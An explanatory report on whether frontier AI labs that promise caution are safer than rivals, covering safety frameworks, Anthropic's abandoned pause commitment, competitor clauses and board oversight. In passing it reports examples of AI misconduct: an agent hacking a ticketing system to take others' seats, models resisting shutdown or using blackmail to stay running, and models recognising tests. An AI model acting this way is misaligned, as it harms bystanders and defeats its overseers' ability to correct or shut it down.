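# Is a Frontier AI Lab That Promises Caution a Safer Developer Than Its Competitors?

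## The claim and the questions it contains

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of them say publicly that they take particular care in doing so. Some also argue that this care makes them better suited than their rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Governments, customers, investors and job applicants have to decide how much weight to give that argument. It combines several claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

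Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, and its weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. In November 2026 the leading models were close in capability. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another.

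The labs define AGI differently. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of founding principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. A system that reasons well but cannot complete a job on its own might meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's, so two labs that promise care on the way to AGI may be referring to different stages of AI development.

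Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger protections. A model might cross one threshold, for example, when it could give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The protections, called mitigations, include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, and security around its weights.

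### The harms at issue

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. It can result from misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal people did not intend. Dragan and colleagues give a small example in which someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. The same tendency could be much harder to correct in a far more capable system. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to keep themselves running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

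Theft of the weights makes both dangers worse, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its filing, Anthropic says the thieves could be hostile states, company insiders, or people hired under a false identity. Dragan and colleagues also list accidents and structural risks as harms, but they concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where a single developer's precautions have the most direct effect.

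The argument for a careful lab depends on that effect being large. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of disaster depend on what the developer does, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. He says the chance of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the identity of the developer matters a good deal.

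### How the labs describe their caution

Anthropic makes the comparison with other developers most openly. Its *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, says the company is making a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's earlier essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), gives the technical argument that some serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need such models to study them.

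OpenAI's Charter commits the company to doing the research that would make AGI safe. It also includes a more unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter was still on the company's website in August 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by the chief executive, does not repeat the pledge. Altman emphasizes caution under uncertainty and iterative deployment, which means releasing each new level of capability so that society can learn to deal with it. He also holds that no lab can secure a good future alone.

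Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind promise proactive planning and say that even a small possibility of harm from such a powerful technology "must be taken seriously and prevented". The company's later *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal council that reviews research and projects against the company's AI principles, and a separate AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg.

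Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, bases its case on having a single product, a safe superintelligence. SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them, and says its business model is insulated from short-term commercial pressure. In its statement, SSI names no measure that outsiders could use to tell whether safety is ahead.

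Of these four, only Anthropic plainly compares itself with less careful developers. SSI implies a contrast with companies driven by product cycles, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly describe their own conduct. Before asking whether "the careful lab" is safer than its competitors, it helps to check whether the lab has claimed to be.

These descriptions are weak evidence by themselves, since a company benefits from a reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A frank admission of danger is not much stronger evidence, since companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of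 risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, also found that Anthropic played down the danger and tried hard to sound normal.

### Three claims in one

When people call a lab the safe one, they may mean any of the following:

- The lab intends to be careful.
- Its systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe than a rival's systems of equal capability.
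- The world is safer because the lab exists.

Amodei makes something close to all three claims in a few paragraphs: Anthropic set out to build the technology carefully, to develop strong safeguards, and to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. Each claim can be true while the next is false, as an example with two invented labs will show.

Suppose that Alder's founders are sincere about caution. They test at length and delay releases, but their method for training a model to behave honestly has a flaw that their tests miss. Birch has no special ideals, but it happens to use a more reliable method and has hired better security staff. Alder's systems are then more dangerous than Birch's, despite its founders' good intentions. This is an ordinary possibility in a young field. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that no one yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems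 to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless.

Now suppose instead that Alder's systems really are safer, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, compared with 2% for Birch's. Alder's effect on the world's risk then depends on how everyone else behaves. If the labs' failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the product of each lab's chance of avoiding one. If both labs operate and Birch's risk stays at 2%, that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

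| Situation | Alder | Birch | Third lab | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch works alone | – | 2% | – | 2.0% |
| Alder joins, Birch carries on as before | 1% | 2% | – | 3.0% |
| Alder joins, Birch hurries to keep up | 1% | 3% | – | 4.0% |
| Alder joins, Birch copies its safeguards | 1% | 0.5% | – | 1.5% |
| No Alder, and a lab like Birch takes its place | – | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

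In the second and third rows, Alder's systems are safer than Birch's, but the world would have been better off without Alder. Alder would have to cut Birch's risk by roughly half, through its example, its research or its influence on the law, to keep the total where it was when Birch worked alone. The last row assumes that another lab as risky as Birch would have entered if Alder hadn't. In that case, Alder's arrival cuts the total from 4% to 3%, even if Birch never changes its behavior.

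Anthropic's "calculated bet" depends on the assumption that a careful lab mostly displaces a worse one and does not simply add a competitor. The words "if powerful AI is coming regardless" amount to this assumption. Someone who doubts it can reject the bet and still accept everything Anthropic says about its intentions and its models.

### Safer than a rival, and safe enough

Alder's 1% chance of catastrophe is half of Birch's 2%, which makes Alder safer than its competitor but doesn't show that its risk is acceptable. A lab is safe enough only if its risk is within a limit that the people exposed to it would accept, and even the safest lab in the field can be far over that limit.

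Amodei does make an absolute claim, which is that the right choices can make risks very small, though never precisely zero. That claim needs its own evidence, which is hard to get. Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that every significant one is gone. Similarly, Anthropic told investors in its filing that new capabilities may come to light only after it has deployed a model, which it might then have to withdraw or retrain, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. CBS News reported that the company also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

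How much it helps to be the safest lab depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic's 2023 essay lays out a range of possibilities. If the problem is easy, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and labs would differ little in their risk of losing control of a model, though misuse would remain a danger. If it is hard but soluble with a large scientific effort, a careful developer could be much safer than a careless one. If it is essentially insoluble, nobody should build very advanced systems, and even a careful lab's model would be a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to sound the alarm, and Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

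The essay warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Several years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with both, which makes it hard to judge a lab's safety from its record. Those years can still provide some evidence of how one lab's conduct compares with another's.

Even the relative claim has no definite meaning until the speaker names a rival, because a lab may compare well with one competitor and badly with another. "The industry" is too vague to test. The labs' models must also be similarly capable for the comparison to show the effect of caution, since a careless company with a weak model may pose less danger than a careful one with the strongest model.

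The claim also needs a date, because models and commitments both change. A finding about last year's Claude and GPT models does not settle anything about Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's filings that its mission statement for 2016 and 2017 included helping the world build safe AI technology. A critic quoted by Fortune observed that the current missions of OpenAI's foundation and business do not explicitly mention safety. This change shows why an old statement cannot be taken as a current one, but it does not show that OpenAI's systems became more dangerous, since the company still discusses safety elsewhere.

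The type of harm matters just as much. Excellent filters against misuse do not stop an employee from copying the weights. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that SSI had no product when Nvidia took a stake in it. The public therefore had no SSI product to misuse, but that is almost no evidence of whether SSI could control a superintelligence. Someone could check a claim such as "In November 2026, lab X's newest model was less likely than lab Y's to give a novice useful help with a pathogen."

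### What an assessor has to find out

The three claims need different evidence. The first four questions below concern the lab's intentions and whether they are likely to last, the fifth concerns its systems, and the sixth concerns the world.

1. What has the lab promised? An intention becomes checkable once the lab states what it will do and when. OpenAI's pledge to help a rival has a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and does not settle who judges whether the rival is safety-conscious.

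2. Who can enforce the promise? If only the lab's own leaders can hold it to its word, they can also release it. The critic in Fortune made a related point about OpenAI: when a mission does not mention safety, it is hard to hold the boards accountable for it.

3. What does competition do to it? Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritise. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that, embedded evaluators aside (outside assessors who work within the lab), the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

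4. What does the record show? Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. An assessor would want to know which points, what each choice cost, and which promises the lab weakened or dropped over the same years.

5. How do the results compare? Sincere, well-kept promises can still produce a flawed model, so this takes evidence about the systems themselves: tests that put several labs' models through the same tasks, and incidents counted in the same way for each lab.

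6. What happens to total risk? Amodei acknowledges forces on both sides. A leading lab can draw its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and a lab that is ahead also accelerates the field.

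## What the promise binds the lab to do

A safety framework can run to dozens of pages and contain only a few promises that an outsider could catch the lab breaking. Seven questions help to find them:

1. Who has to act?
2. What event triggers the duty?
3. What must the lab then do, or stop doing?
4. By when?
5. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
6. Which exceptions apply?
7. Who can change the promise, and how much notice must they give?

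Google DeepMind's statement that even a small possibility of harm "must be taken seriously and prevented" does not specify who has to act, what event starts the duty, or any date. As a result, few events short of a disaster could show that the company had broken its commitment.

A goal that Anthropic set in February 2026 is much easier to test. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, the company aimed to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, its internal method would have to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. The test would be a written comparison of the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and it describes such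 goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, so a promise can be testable without binding the lab that makes it.

A testable promise can also require very little. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a public test. Anyone can check that figure, but a model that was dishonest nearly half the time on the test would still pass.

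### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI that gives Williams and Freund's own views. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

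Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contains the promise, which it calls "a public commitment", that the company will neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its protections keep the risk acceptable. This wording answers the first four questions fairly well. Anthropic must act, the trigger is a dangerous capability, the duty is to put protections in place or stop, and the protections must come first. The promise is weaker on the last three questions.

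Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and over time it gave itself more room for judgment. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked.

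The exceptions also grew. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund recount that version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. This is a competitor clause, wording that lets a lab relax its own protections when rivals lack comparable ones. It required neither an emergency nor a bad actor, so an ordinary commercial rival could trigger it.

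Anthropic could also amend the policy, and did so repeatedly. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological and chemical threats it had in mind came much more from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards than from the few employees able to steal a model. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also show how much depends on the seventh question, because a lab can rewrite a duty it finds hard to meet.

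### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version removed the language that implied a pause and was divided into parts that bind the company to very different degrees. Anthropic has revised the text four times since. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, which keeps the same structure.

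| Part of the policy | Example | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitments | Keep ASL-3 protections, or better, on models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | To do this whatever rivals do |
| Industry-wide recommendations | Security that could stop a state from stealing model weights | To promote the measure, with no promise to adopt it alone |
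| Roadmap goals | Match the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks by a set date | To report progress publicly |
| Risk Reports | Publish an overall assessment of risk every three to six months | To publish on time and explain why it is going ahead |
| Commitments that depend on rivals | Delay development when clearly in the lead | To act when it judges that the conditions hold |

The unilateral commitments mostly preserve what Anthropic was already doing. ASL-3 protections include filters on dangerous requests, access controls, continuous testing for jailbreaks and security measures. Williams and Freund stress that the company lowered none of its existing protections, but it did weaken its promises about future ones. Security against theft by states, for example, was part of the next safety level and is now only a recommendation to the industry. Under the old policy, once a model could automate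 an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic also had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped both the threshold and the duty two weeks after reporting that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

Risk Reports are new, and they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, which readers can dispute individually. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Under the policy, Anthropic may change the practices it describes in a report, but it must disclose the change.

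The commitments that depend on rivals are the nearest thing left to the old pause. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and they apply in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
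- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.

Most plausible cases fall between these two. Anthropic has no clear lead if a rival is close behind, and the condition about strong safety measures fails if even one rival at the frontier is careless. So in a close race with one careless competitor, Anthropic has not promised to delay. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but no one can check whether it has done so.

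The change also reversed what happens when the facts are unclear. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker protections and adopts stronger ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and that uncertainty, which would once have left the strong protections in place, now leaves it free to carry on with the weaker ones.

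Later revisions tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Anthropic tightened it in April 2026 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, request external reviews of Risk Reports. It loosened the policy in July. Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all regular staff with normal clearance could see them. The board approves amendments after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish each new version with a record of the changes, but it can wait until the day the version takes effect, so it can change the promise without giving the public any advance notice.

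### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

The policy was soon tested on its threshold for the automation of research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

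Doubling here means making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Yearly gains multiply, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, a year at double the pace would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9), rather than 18 times.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed over three versions of the company's share prospectus. In the first, Anthropic gave a general warning that it might notice an acceleration too late. In the second it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and in the third it said it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and did not claim that a current model had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future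 models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

The nonprofit evaluator METR had already raised the issue in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, Zinner reports, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own estimate of the recent speed-up was roughly twofold, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show which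 side of 2 the company is on, so a trigger that looks exact can still leave the decision to whoever interprets the data.

Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. Under the revision, a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might stay steady. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic made the change to avoid a finding, but it defined the threshold, gathered the evidence and announced the result itself.

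The policy did not require Anthropic to stop when it met the threshold. It commits the company to complete ambitious security projects, to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to publish the results subject to outside review. It sets no dates for the security projects. The stronger measures in the neighbouring column, including protection against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, are recommendations to the industry.

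Anthropic later made a commitment outside the policy. In a post on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The trigger, the duty and the length of the wait are all clear, so outsiders with enough access could check whether Anthropic complies. However, the wait is voluntary and far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same post.

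### Why Anthropic gave up the pause commitment

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that developers face a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Because the risk to society depends on all the developers together, Anthropic thinks it makes little sense to hold one of them to an absolute standard.

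Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also described some practical difficulties. The science of testing was too immature to show clearly that a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and rivals to act. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could provide some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

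Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote a longer defence of it. One argument for the new version, Williams and Freund explain, is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant very expensive safeguards or a halt. Failing to declare it might have falsely reassured the public.

Later events fit this argument to some extent. Anthropic declared a major threshold met within nine months of removing the pause, and days after it became legally obliged to disclose risks when pitching to investors. Those disclosure duties could explain the announcement just as well. Supporters of the argument also have to accept that declaring a threshold became easier because less follows from it. Anthropic could instead have addressed the incentive by keeping the consequences and letting someone outside the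 company make the declaration. It answers that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports, and that it is treating external review as an experiment.

Anthropic's account of the old policy's successes further complicates its case. The company says that having to comply pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that meeting the ASL-3 standard proved feasible. Those gains came from requirements that staff believed they had to satisfy before launching a model. Anthropic hopes that public but non-binding goals will create the same pressure. It met its jailbreak goal almost three months early, which is some evidence that such goals can do so, though it had chosen a target it was moderately confident of reaching.

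### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and that some people lost trust in the company as a result. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, describing it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. People choose employers, make investments and support or oppose laws partly because of such commitments, and they cannot undo those decisions when the text changes.

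A more radical objection is that the old policy never committed Anthropic to anything, since the company could rewrite it whenever a pause became unattractive. On this view, Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought it was a good idea at the time. Defenders can reply that everyone expected a new kind of policy to change, and that the first version provided for regular updates. But people who expect a company to refine its thresholds and tests may not expect it to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold.

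The texts settle part of this dispute. Anthropic did describe the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, so its critics are right that it made a promise. But the promise always had an exception, which had been broad since October 2024. Anthropic did not claim that a reckless rival had forced the change. It wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others pressed on, "has not yet arisen", so it removed the rule before the rule had required it to pause. Much of the accusation of bad faith depends on what employees told recruits, donors or officials about how firm the policy was, which no version of the policy can show.

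Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They think the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception (which would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding), or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third.

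Williams and Freund also see serious drawbacks. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable, and a report of high risk will alarm the public less than a halt would. Other labs may copy the weaker promises without the transparency. Anthropic could have unilaterally promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Williams and Freund conclude that the overall effect depends on how the company carries out the policy and how its rivals respond.

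An honest statement that a lab may not stop is more useful to the public than a false assurance that it will, but it does not make the lab's models any safer. Anyone who counted the pause commitment as a reason to think Anthropic safer than its rivals now needs a different reason.

### Competitor clauses and the shifting baseline

Other labs had also made their promises depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework the same year that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted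 similar ones. This exception is looser because it does not specify how many organisations would have to adopt protocols or how similar those protocols would have to be.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk. The wording sounds stricter than OpenAI's, but "uniquely" can work as a competitor clause, releasing Meta from the promise once a rival's model offers the same dangerous help.

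All of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what exists without it. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, one lab's refusal to provide it may protect nobody. But this reasoning becomes a problem when every lab uses it and includes the others' latest models in its baseline.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% without advanced AI, and three labs each follow a rule that no release may add more than 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk.

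| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase the lab reports | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's first model | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Lab B's first model | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Lab C's first model | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Lab A's second model | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Lab B's second model | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

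After five releases the risk has doubled, even though every lab has kept its rule. No lab had to lie or act recklessly for this to happen, because each treated the risk the others had just created as part of the background.

The same reasoning can also keep a risk in place. Suppose two labs sell equally dangerous models, and the chance of an attack is 2% if either model is available and 1% if neither is. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would not lower that chance. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the two together double the chance of an attack.

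OpenAI may lower its standards when a rival does, but it must keep them stricter than the rival's, which limits the damage. Under its current policy, Anthropic instead promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide whether to go ahead, but if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to do so, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

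A fixed baseline would stop the slide more directly. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Measured that way, Lab B's second model would count as part of a full percentage point of added risk. A fixed baseline can also require a lab to withhold something that a competitor already sells to anyone, which a lab under commercial pressure will find hard to accept.

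## Who can hold the lab to its promise

An assessor can check whether a lab's promise depends only on its leaders' word by trying to name a person or body who could enforce it. The enforcer would need to be able to stop a training run or release when the chief executive wants to go ahead, know enough about the model to tell when to do so, and keep their position afterwards, because people who expect to lose their jobs over a veto will hesitate to use it.

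Many safety roles meet only one or two of these conditions. A head of safety who works for the chief executive may read every test result but lacks the power to hold the lab to its promise. An outside director may have a vote on dismissing the chief executive but hear of a problem only if management reports it.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board had unusual formal power in 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and investors could not vote to replace them. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

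After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft (the company's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat on the board.

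Nobody outvoted the directors or took them to court, but investors and staff could leave, and the board would then have controlled a company with almost no employees. The board had also given the staff very little explanation, which made them harder to win over.

The crisis is imperfect evidence about safety vetoes, because the board was not trying to stop a particular dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board lacked accurate safety information as well as the ability to make its decision last. Directors who could point to a failed safety test might have kept more staff support, but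 they would have faced the same financial pressure.

### OpenAI's structure since the crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors and can remove them. At the time of the change, the foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%.

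The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before they let OpenAI restructure. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order further mitigations or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

This veto is set out more clearly than any at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But the committee relies largely on OpenAI's staff to tell it what the models can do, and it is close to the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stayed off the board of the business, but at the time of the reorganisation the foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. If the committee blocked a valuable product, it would also face investors and employees with even more money at stake than in 2023.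 The two attorneys general could support the committee, because they can act if OpenAI breaks the terms.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation, though a committee of the board can reverse that decision. The advisory group probably knows the most about the models, but it cannot stop a release by itself.

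### Anthropic's trust and its founders

TIME reports that during OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Anthropic addresses the problem of control through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board.

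The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with directors who would stop it.

The trust might not have enough board votes to prevail in a dispute with the founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the seven seats are filled. The trust elects three directors, and shareholders elect three more in elections where the founders have most of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's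 president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore count on only three of the seven votes against the founders. It would need the seventh director to agree with it, and it could not replace that director without the committee's consent.

The trust had more formal power before the company listed its shares, but did not fully use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the trust could then fill four of the seven board seats. One of the four had been empty since May, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how trustees might lose their powers.

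The seven founders have much firmer control. They jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the founders owned only about 10% of it, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Issuing more shares does not dilute their votes. The arrangement ends 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus. The trust would keep its own rights after that. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks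 more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

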